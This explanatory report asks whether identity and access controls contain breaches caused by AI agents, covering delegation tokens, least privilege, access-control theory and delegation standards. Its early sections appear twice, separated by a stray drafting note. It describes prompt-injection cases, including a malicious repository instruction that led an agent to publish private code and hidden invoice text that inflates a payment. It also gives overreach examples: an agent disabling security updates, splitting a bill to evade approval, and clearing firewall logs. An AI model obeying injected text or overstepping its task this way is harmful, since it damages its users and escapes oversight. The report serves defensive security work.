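# Do conventional identity and access controls contain security breaches caused by AI agents?

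## How identity and access controls apply to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out using the tools and credentials it is connected to. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and install patches. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers, including the wrong ones, whereas an agent sends the email, changes the record or makes the payment itself. It can do this only because someone gave it an account, a key or a permission.

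Identity and access controls establish who or what is acting (authentication) and decide what it may do (authorisation). Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that agents reach company systems through controls designed for people and ordinary software. The guiding rule of those controls is least privilege, which means that an account gets only the permissions its work requires. Practice fell well short of this rule before agents arrived. The paper cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub that found 99.8% of them over-privileged.

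### One request, from employee to database

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a design paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, uses an example to show where each control applies. In the example, a company deploys an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders in a company database and proposes payments. The agent makes small payments on its own.

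Suppose an employee in accounts payable uses an AI agent. The employee authenticates through the company's single sign-on, one login that covers many systems. The agent has its own entry in the company directory and authenticates separately, with its own credentials. The login system then issues the agent a token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service, often with limits on scope and lifetime. This token identifies both the employee and the agent, and it lets the agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. Security engineers call this delegation because the employee passes some of their authority to the agent, which acts on their behalf.

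The employee asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The language model turns the request into a structured call to a tool, for example to look up a purchase order. Software around the model sends the call to a tool server, a program that connects the agent to the database, often through a common standard named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server checks the token. The database checks again, finds that the agent has read-only access, and returns the order. If the model had tried to alter the order, the database would have refused, whatever the model's reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the model's choice to call a tool as only a proposal and requires the authorisation decision to be made outside the model.

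Payment requires a stricter check. In the coalition's sample rule, the payment service accepts a request only if the agent holds the role of invoice agent and the employee holds the role of accounts-payable analyst. A role is a named set of permissions that goes with a job. The amount must be no more than 5,000, the supplier must be on an approved list, and a computed risk score must be below 70. Larger payments need a person's approval. Logs record which agent acted, for which employee, on what resource, and whether the service allowed the action. If payments to a new supplier suddenly jump, security staff can revoke or narrow the agent's credentials, or switch off automatic payment.

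Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. The database may correctly recognise the invoice agent and still let it do far too much.

### How agents come by their access

The invoice agent has its own identity, which is the arrangement that the coalition recommends. Many real agents run on something cruder.

One common shortcut is to give an agent a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used these accounts for jobs such as nightly backups, but Surapani and colleagues explain that they suit agents poorly. A conventional service account runs a stable program against a fixed set of resources, so an administrator can list in advance what it needs. An agent chooses its tools as it works, and it gains access to more resources whenever someone connects a new tool, even if nobody has changed its code. If several agents share a service account,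 it must also have the permissions that all of them need, and the logs identify only the account. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to eliminate shared accounts as an early step, although its paper allows a group of collaborating agents to share one if the company protects and rotates the account's keys.

The other shortcut is the user's own login. NIST_PLACEHOLDER

The draft above breaks off at a stray placeholder. Please discard it and use the complete section below.

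## How identity and access controls apply to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and credentials and chooses its own steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and install patches. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person decides whether to act on it, but an agent sends the email, changes the record or makes the payment itself. It can do so only because someone gave it an account, a key or a permission.

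Identity and access controls establish who or what is acting (authentication) and decide what it may do (authorisation). Agents reach company systems through controls that engineers designed for people and ordinary software, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. The main principle behind these controls is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. Organisations were falling well short of this before agents arrived. The paper cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

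### One request, from employee to database

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a design paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, uses a worked example to show where each control applies. A company deploys an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders in a database and proposes payments. The agent makes small payments on its own.

An employee in accounts payable authenticates by signing in through the company's single sign-on, one login that covers many systems. The agent has its own entry in the company directory and authenticates with its own credentials. The login system then issues the agent a token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service, often with limits on scope and lifetime. This token identifies both the employee and the agent, and its scope covers viewing invoices and proposing payments for certain cost centres.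 Security engineers call this delegation, meaning that the employee gives the agent some of their authority and the agent acts on their behalf.

The employee asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The language model turns the request into a structured call to a tool, for example to look up a purchase order. Software around the model sends the call to a tool server, a program that connects the agent to the database, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool server checks the token. The database checks again, finds that the agent has read-only access, and returns the order. If the model had tried to alter the order, the database would have refused, regardless of the model's reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the model's choice to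 call a tool is only a proposal and that the decision to authorise it must be made outside the model.

Payments require a stricter check. In the coalition's sample rule, the payment service accepts a request only if the agent has the role of invoice agent and the employee has the role of accounts-payable analyst. A role is a named set of permissions that goes with a job. The amount must also be 5,000 or less, the supplier must be on an approved list, and a computed risk score must be below 70. Larger payments need a person's approval. Logs record which agent acted, for which employee, on what resource, and whether the service allowed the action. If payments to a new supplier suddenly jump, security staff can revoke or narrow the agent's credentials, or switch off automatic payment.

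Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. The database may correctly recognise the invoice agent and still let it do far too much.

### How agents come by their access

The invoice agent has its own identity, which is the arrangement that the coalition recommends. Many real agents run on something cruder.

A common shortcut is to run an agent under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used these accounts for jobs such as nightly backups. Surapani and colleagues explain that they suit agents badly because they were a fit for stable programs that use a fixed set of resources, where an administrator can list in advance what the program needs. An agent chooses its tools as it works, and it gains access to more resources whenever someone connects a new tool, even though nobody has changed its code. If several agents share one service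 account, the account must have the permissions of all of them, and the logs don't show which agent acted. The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to eliminate shared accounts as an early step, but in the same paper it accepts one shared by a group of collaborating agents if the company protects and rotates its keys.

The other shortcut is to let the agent use the user's own login, either by giving it their password or by running it on their computer under their account. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, reports that this has quickly become common. The agent can then do whatever the user can do, and the records attribute its actions to the user. Developers also like to give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let anyone who presents them use a service, without identifying who that is.

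Giving an agent its own identity lets a company's records show which actions the agent took, but it does not by itself narrow the agent's access. A company can grant broad permissions to a properly registered agent as easily as to a shared account.

### Where a breach starts

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from content it should only process.

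Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will get an equivalent. Its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The Record, a news site, quotes the same post as calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. Better models may weaken that forecast, but it explains why so much advice concentrates on what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

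A hijacked agent is one that an outsider steers, usually in this way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of an email-monitoring agent that reads a phishing message and downloads malware.

A thief who has an agent's key or token can call the services directly without tricking the model, so any training or filter that might have made the agent refuse does not stop the thief. The directorate warns that theft is easiest when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them poorly. NIST adds that keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping tokens from attackers.

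Other breaches involve no attacker. An agent overreaches when it exceeds its task without an outsider steering it. The directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent makes an honest mistake when it attempts the task it was given but gets it wrong, perhaps because the instruction was ambiguous or the model invented a fact. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder after a vague request to delete one has made a mistake, but if nobody asked it to delete anything, it has overreached. Real cases will not always be so easy to classify.

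One of the directorate's scenarios is hard to classify. A company gives a patching agent write access across its devices' file systems. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. The closest category is a hijacked agent, although the person directing it works for the company.

### Needed, excess and unauthorised access

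All of these can reach the database as a request with a valid credential. The check compares the request with the permissions on file, regardless of why the request was made. Sorting damage by the access used to cause it therefore helps in judging the controls.

Needed access is the set of permissions that the agent's current task requires. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a bill and pays an approved supplier 4,000 instead of 400. The payment is under the limit and the supplier is on the list, so it goes through. Someone who hijacked the agent could cause the same payment. No permission setting could block it without also blocking legitimate payments the agent has to make. A company can lower the limit or require approval, but then the agent can do less of the task on its own.

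An agent has excess access when it holds permissions that its current task does not require. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with a broad, older type of token. To summarise the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code), the assistant needs two read-only tools. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. They cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository steered such an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. They argue that a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this. Least privilege should stop this kind of damage, and when it happens, the fault lies in the permissions granted. The patching agent also had excess access, since installing a patch does not require deleting firewall logs.

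Unauthorised access is access that the agent was never granted and gained through a flaw or someone else's credential. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials, which are working keys that nobody manages any more. For example, an agent with read access to one database might find an administrator's forgotten key and use it to change a second database. The second database would accept the key because it is still valid, even though the agent should not have it. This is an enforcement failure if enforcement includes managing keys.

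A breach is contained if its damage stays within the access the agent needs, even if that damage is serious. For example, an agent that prepares the payroll needs the salary file. If someone hijacks the agent and obtains that file, the breach is serious, but the permissions have still contained it.

It is harder to separate needed access from excess access in advance than after an incident. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The GitHub assistant's next task, for example, might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, so a token that covers a day's work gives more access than most of the day's tasks need. The agent needs no access once a task ends, so a token that still works an hour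 later is all excess access, and it is worth stealing because it still works.

### Stopping damage, limiting it and catching it in time

Refusing an agent's request prevents the damage it would have caused. A payment limit or a short-lived token may still allow some harm, but less of it. Logs and alarms help only if someone notices the problem and revokes the agent's access before all the damage is done.

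Agents make that last kind of protection difficult. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that an intruder who acts through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. Revoking access may also fail to stop an attacker. In another of the directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions that it stored at start-up, so an attacker can keep using an approval that a fresh check might refuse. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends delegated tokens that last seconds to minutes, with revocation in near real time, but these measures cannot recall private code once somebody has published it.

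Human approval can prevent damage if the person reads the request. NIST is concerned about consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure is hard to interpret on its own because most of those requests may have deserved approval.

### Why isolation counts separately

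Isolation uses sandboxes (closed environments for running code), network rules and similar controls to limit what a running program can reach, separately from its permissions. If an agent holds a valid token for an outside file-sharing service but its sandbox has no route to the internet, it cannot upload anything. Isolation stopped the upload, even though the agent's permissions were too broad. An agent can also escape its sandbox and reach a database that refuses it access, in which case isolation failed and authorisation worked. Grouping isolation and authorisation together as "access control" hides whether least privilege helped contain the agent.

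The Australian Signals Directorate likewise lists isolation under its own heading, separate from privileges and authentication. NIST suggests sandboxes for agents that run on a user's computer, where the user's login would otherwise give them access to nearly everything. Isolation there compensates for excess access that nobody has removed, and can also keep the agent from reaching forgotten keys that would give it access it was never meant to have.

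## What access-control theory says permissions can and cannot stop

Much of the theory behind these controls dates from the 1970s, when many people had begun to share one computer and needed protection from each other's errors and malice. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the many mechanisms then in use with a single table, now known as the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object (a thing that needs protection). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A simplified matrix for the invoice agent's company might look like this:

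| | Invoices | Purchase orders | Supplier list | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | read | read | propose, pay |
| Accounts-payable analyst | read, write | read | read | propose, approve |
| Purchasing manager | read | read, write | read, write | none |

When the database refuses to let the invoice agent alter a purchase order, it is looking up the agent's cell, which contains only "read".

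### The guarantee and its conditions

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved a version of this guarantee for a small programming language they defined, in which every piece of code runs with a maximum authority and every memory location has an owner. They showed that code can change a location only if its authority covers that location's owner. The proof follows the program one step at a time and makes no assumptions about the code's purpose.

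This means that if enforcement is sound, an agent's direct actions stay within its granted rights no matter what it attempts, even if a malicious email has influenced it. The proof covers only changes to data. Code in the language can read anything it holds a reference to, so the theorem gives no protection against leaks.

Sound enforcement is hard to achieve. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the main requirement complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object and have a foolproof way to identify who is asking. They also reported that in penetration tests of many general-purpose systems, users had always been able to reach information they had no right to. Parkinson and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for agents, that every route by which an agent can act passes through the component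 that issues its credentials. They consider this their design's most demanding assumption, because tools often contain their own credentials and tool servers may keep old tokens.

Permissions restrict only what an agent can do directly. An agent without the right to change the supplier list can still email the purchasing manager and ask for a change.

### Whether a right can spread

The matrix changes as people, and some programs, grant rights, connect tools and create new agents. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty this creates by asking whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file in any way. An administrator must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

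Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) models a protection system as a matrix of access rights and a fixed set of commands that can change it. Each command checks for certain rights in the matrix and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not have it before. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak.

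The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and ownership links each square to the next. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for all machines whether that will happen.

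Despite this result, the database can still easily check each request the invoice agent sends, because it only has to look up a cell. It may also still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. They gave a procedure for deciding safety when each command performs only one operation, but admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Safety is also decidable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, although deciding it probably takes exponential time. According to the chapter *Foundational Results* in the textbook *Computer Security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later identified two errors in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about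 single-operation systems, but the main result still holds.

Companies should keep agents away from the commands that change the matrix. If no agent can grant rights or create accounts, a company has far fewer sequences of commands to worry about. Harrison and colleagues advise removing from the matrix any subject that the analyst trusts not to pass the right on, since otherwise the test will trivially return "unsafe". But an agent that reads email from strangers should stay in the matrix even if its owner trusts the model, because someone else may be steering it.

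### From 800 write permissions to one

Least privilege is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. They expected it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

A broad token can give an agent far more access than its task needs. In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub assistant has roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and its user has 50 repositories. If every tool works in every repository, the broad token covers about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, 800 of which can change something. For a task that needs one write tool on one repository, narrowing the token to fit the task removes 799 of those 800 combinations, or 99.9% of the agent's write access.

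An agent that has been hijacked, or has merely misunderstood its instructions, can no longer alter the other 49 repositories or use the other 15 write tools on the repository where it is working. This protection works even if nobody detects the attack or the mistake.

Suppose the remaining permission lets the agent edit files in the repository for a company's payment software. A hijacked agent can insert a back door or delete a fraud check. If the company releases new code automatically, its customers will soon be running the altered version. Least privilege cannot remove this permission, because the agent needs it for its task. Cutting permissions by 99.9% therefore does not cut expected harm by 99.9%, because an attacker may have wanted only the permission that was left. Parkinson and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal, which caps how much extra authority an agent can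 hold over time. They write that the cap "limits exposure rather than harm", since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

### Permissions that are harmless singly

The count of 800 leaves out read permissions. Suppose the user cuts the write permissions to one, for a public repository, but leaves the 24 read-only tools working in all 50 repositories, reasoning that reading changes nothing. A hijacked agent can then publish the code in all 48 private repositories by copying it into the public one. The agent needs both permissions to do this, because reading private code does no damage by itself and an agent that has seen nothing private has no private code to publish.

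Reviewers who approve permissions one at a time will miss this. Parkinson and colleagues adopt an existing rule that, within one session, no agent may have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. Applying the rule requires tracking what the agent has already read, because private code stays in the agent's context after the permission to read it expires. In their simulation, a hijacked agent gained read access to eight private repositories, but the rule blocked both of its attempts to publish, including one made after the read permissions had expired. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation is not evidence of how it would perform in practice.

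In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without it passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson wrote that even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the program can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, but the customer usually sees no sign of a leak.

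Lampson described three kinds of leak. A program can store data where the program's owner can read it later. It can hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, meaning something never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer. Forbidding the program to call any other program would certainly prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this quite impractical.

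Agents can leak far more through the second route. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An agent's legitimate outputs are emails, documents and code, and restricting them to a few bits would make the agent useless. Lampson's first condition is that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, so an agent that carries notes from one task to the next fails it.

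### Controlling where information goes

Information-flow control addresses the confinement problem by attaching restrictions to the data. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not the paths by which a set of rights lets information move between objects. In Denning's model, every object has a security class, and rules specify which classes may flow into which. When a program combines data from two objects, the result takes a class at least as restrictive as both. The program may put the result into a third object only if the rules allow the result's class to flow into that object's class. For example, a summary drawn from medical and financial records may go only into a file cleared for both.

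With labels like these, the coding assistant could write to the public repository before it read any private code, but not afterwards. It could keep both permissions because the system would block the flow of information from the private code to the public repository.

Finding all the flows is hard. Denning describes a program that sets *b* to zero only if *a* is zero. If *b* started at some other value, anyone who looks at it afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the program left *b* unchanged. For ordinary programs, a compiler can find such dependencies in the source code. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), used this to prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input.

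A language model has no source code of that kind to inspect. Any sentence in its context might affect any sentence it writes, so a cautious system must give all of the model's output the most restrictive label found in its context. After a day of varied work, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository. Even when the user wants to do this, their rule requires either an exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the material first. Denning's model also leaves out covert channels.

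Still, flow rules cover cases that a list of permissions misses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Permission to read the records does not settle whether the assistant may send them, so a company that checks only read access leaves the sending uncontrolled.

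### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure in which every permission check worked as designed. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output destroyed the billing records.

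Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the output, but no way to specify which one to use. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

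Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. It applies automatically to a program's requests, without the program having to specify which permission it is using. The broad GitHub token works in much the same way. When the assistant names a repository, the token grants access to it, whether the name came from the user or from a malicious comment.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that names an object and proves that the holder may use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

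A capability system stores the access matrix by row, as a list of what each subject can use, and the more common access control list stores it by column, as a list of who can use each object. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two behave differently once a system is running. With access control lists, a program can receive a file's name separately from any right to use the file, which is how the compiler went wrong, whereas a capability includes both the name and the right. The paper adds that access control lists in practice give rights to whole user accounts, while capability systems can give them to a single running program. That would suit an agent whose needs change with each task.

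Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but they do not stop every confused deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues proved that an attacker can sometimes succeed without giving the deputy a reference to anything, by influencing how it uses its own capabilities. Restricting programs to rule this out would make the language they studied useless for almost all practical purposes. Many hijacked agents are in the same position as the deputy. An attacker can use a malicious invoice to get an agent to make a payment without naming a forbidden file, because the agent already has the capability to make payments as part of its job.

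Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead, recording where each value came from so that the system can check whether an outsider's input has influenced a sensitive action. This is information-flow control applied to trust instead of secrecy, and they proved that it prevents confused-deputy attacks in their language. It is hard to apply to agents, however. A rule against any payment influenced by outside text would stop all of the invoice agent's work, because every invoice comes from outside.

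Zhou and Zhang suggest a finer distinction, in which a document may supply facts for a decision without having authority to approve it. An invoice could then set the amount of a payment but not add its sender to the list of approved suppliers. This would block much fraud, though not an inflated bill from an approved supplier.

### Why a permission cannot express a purpose

A cell in the access matrix records who may do what to which object, but not their reason for doing it, so the same right permits both an honest payment and a fraudulent one.

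Companies work around this by adding conditions, such as the 5,000 limit, the list of approved suppliers, or a token that expires when the task should be over. These help, but each tests for something software can observe that usually accompanies honest use. A check against purchase orders would catch a payment for goods nobody ordered but miss one backed by a fraudulent order. Lampson saw no general technical solution, other than certifying the program itself, for a service that stays within its permissions but does the wrong job.

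The remaining option is to ask someone. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule that a person must follow before getting access a "prescript". It gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Requiring a manager to approve large payments serves this purpose.

Knowing an agent's purpose is not always enough to decide which permissions to grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same goal can need different permissions. In their example, the agent could write the report by processing the records locally or by sending them to an outside service, and the user might object strongly to the second.

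### Would limiting autonomy do better?

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because they can combine, approve and amplify permissions across a company. Parisel proposes generalising it to "least autonomy", where "autonomy" means all the authority an agent can reach, including the permissions of other agents it can influence. The name is misleading because the theory does not restrict how freely an agent chooses its steps or how long it runs without supervision.

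The method places the company's resources in a tree, with divisions near the top and individual files or services at the bottom. The distance between two actions depends on how far up the tree their resources first share a branch, and is multiplied by a sensitivity weight between 1 and 2. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis keeps only the influence links between agents whose permissions are farther apart than a threshold set by the company. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach along the remaining links.

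A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, no agent's effective autonomy may include two actions further apart than a set limit. Second, the company must have explicitly authorised every link. Third, no pair of agents may form certain dangerous combinations, such as an agent that influences the agent approving its access, or an agent whose reach joins areas the company wants kept apart.

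In Parisel's invented example, one agent requests the release of a restricted item and writes the evidence for the request. A second agent reads the evidence and decides. Each has only the permissions its job requires, so both would pass an ordinary least-privilege review. Yet whoever hijacks the first agent can shape the evidence that the second relies on. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys for sensitive access so that no single deception would be enough, but in this example a single deception could be enough to get the item released.

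The theory offers much less protection against an agent working alone. The conditions on links and dangerous pairs do not apply to it, so only the limit on distance remains. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, even if one reads a file and the other destroys it, so the method would not stop an agent from putting a back door in the one repository it may edit. It can also miss the leak from private repositories to a public one. If both kinds of repository sit in the same low-level branch of a tree like Parisel's, the distance between them is about 0.014, well below the example's limit of 0.5. A company could catch this by putting public and private repositories in distant branches, but only if it had anticipated the danger.

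Least autonomy adds a way to review permissions across several agents, including the power to approve someone else's access. Parisel fairly describes it as a complement to conventional access control, since it still limits authority but extends the limit from one account to a group of connected ones. It may flag many harmless arrangements because it assumes that an agent can use every permission held by any agent it can reach. Parisel tests it only on an imaginary company.

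## What delegation standards and official guidance would enforce

Companies that let one program pass authority to another usually follow published specifications, many of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for the internet. These specifications define which requests a correctly built system should refuse, but they don't show that real systems refuse them. For example, identity specialists want agents' tokens to expire within minutes. But *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group within the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, reports that members have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months.

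### One payment, two agents

Suppose one of the morning's invoices is for 3,200 from an approved supplier. The invoice agent matches it to a purchase order, then starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to make the payment. The sub-agent calls the payment service.

The employee delegates authority to the invoice agent through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. The company's authorisation server issues a token that lists scopes, which are short labels for kinds of action, such as "read invoices" or "create payments". If the agent tries to edit the supplier list, the service refuses because the token has no scope for that. But "create payments" could allow any payment to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets the token specify a single payment of 3,200 to one supplier. NIST says the extension arose from concerns that ordinary scopes were too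 static and coarse.

Someone still has to work out those details. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft by engineers at companies including Okta and OpenAI. They expect a planning step to turn a task given in ordinary language into specific access requests, but they leave the method out of the specification. In this case, the agent learns the amount only by reading the invoice, and by then instructions hidden in the invoice may have hijacked it. If the model chooses the details, the token may describe the payment the attacker wants. A company could reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the payee and amount from the purchase order.

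The invoice agent also has to prove its identity. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, gives each program a unique name and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the system checks evidence such as where the program is running, so an unknown program claiming to be the invoice agent would get none. However, the OpenID Foundation's group points out that identity frameworks cannot represent the difference between two agents that use the same model with different standing instructions, even though they may behave very differently.

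Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token useless on its own by tying it to a private key that the agent's software keeps. The software signs a new proof for each request, and the service rejects any token that arrives without a matching proof.

The employee can edit invoices and approve large payments, but the invoice agent can only read invoices and orders and pay approved suppliers up to 5,000. When the agent delegates a payment to a sub-agent, its software can exchange its token for a narrower one that covers a single payment of 3,200 and expires in a few minutes. A hijacked sub-agent then cannot read other invoices or pay anyone else. The OpenID Foundation's group wants every delegation to reduce privileges in this way. The authorisation server has to enforce the reduction, because an agent that could freely choose its sub-agent's permissions might pass on all of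 its own.

The sub-agent should also check who is giving it work. WIMSE, a set of IETF drafts on identifying software across systems, lets the invoice agent sign a proof for a particular message. The proof names the intended recipient and has an expiry time and a unique identifier, which help the sub-agent reject copies. The proof still works if the message passes through a proxy, which can break the encrypted connection that would otherwise identify the sender.

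The payment service may pass a request through several internal programs, such as a fraud check and a ledger. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the service exchange the incoming token for a signed one that records the user, the purpose and chosen details of the request. The new token lasts minutes at most. If it records the payment amount, the ledger can detect when an attacker who controls the fraud check changes that amount to 4,900. In the draft's basic flow, every later program receives the same token, so authority does not shrink further at each step.

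Finally, the payment service has to check whether company policy allows the payment. AuthZEN standardises the request it sends to a separate policy system and the response it gets back. The policy system would apply the supplier list and the 5,000 limit, but the company still has to write sensible rules.

### Which of these are finished

| Specification | What a correctly built system would refuse | Status in late 2026 |
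|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 scopes | An action of a kind the token does not cover | Finished |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A permitted kind of action with the wrong details | Finished |
| SPIFFE | A program that cannot prove it is the registered agent | Finished and widely used |
| DPoP | A stolen token without its private key | Finished |
| WIMSE | A message from a sender that cannot prove its identity | Drafts |
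| Transaction Tokens | An internal request with altered details or no valid transaction | Draft |
| AuthZEN | Whatever the company's policy forbids | Finished |

The OpenID Foundation's group describes DPoP as still in development, but the IETF published it in 2023. The extension for using DPoP with MCP was still a draft when the group wrote in March 2026. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, which Booth and colleagues also list as a draft.

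The parts designed for long chains are the least settled. The IETF's OAuth working group had agreed on Transaction Tokens but had yet to send them for final approval. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a way to apply them to agents, but it is one engineer's draft. By September, the WIMSE working group had adopted the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft. A separate OAuth specification covers passing identity between organisations, which would matter if a bank ran the payment service. In June, it had been approved and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

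### What gets through when every check passes

These standards are most effective against stolen credentials. A thief who copies the sub-agent's token has only minutes to use it and also needs the private key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any credentials, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them. A thief who takes over the computer running the agent is harder to stop, because that computer can sign valid requests.

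Hijacking, overreach and mistakes can all get through, because the request comes from the real agent with a valid token. Hidden text in an approved supplier's invoice might cause the agent to pay 4,900 instead of 3,200. An overreaching agent might split a 9,000 bill into two payments of 4,500 to avoid waiting for approval. An agent might also pay the same bill twice by mistake. The service will accept all of these payments unless the company's policy checks each one against its purchase order and earlier payments.

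Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorisation decision needs two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of provenance. Rajani and colleagues also wanted systems to track provenance, but the standards in the table deal almost entirely with delegation. A signed token can prove that the employee authorised the agent to make payments, but it does not show that a sentence in a supplier's PDF led to this particular payment. Surapani and colleagues also describe limiting the combined effect of many actions as a major unsolved problem, of which the split payment is a simple example.

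Delays create another gap, because a payment that is acceptable when the agent requests it might not be an hour later, when the service takes it from a queue. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and its trading limit then falls, the system moves to version 42 and rejects the old order. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, and the method requires someone to specify in advance which changes should reduce the agent's authority.

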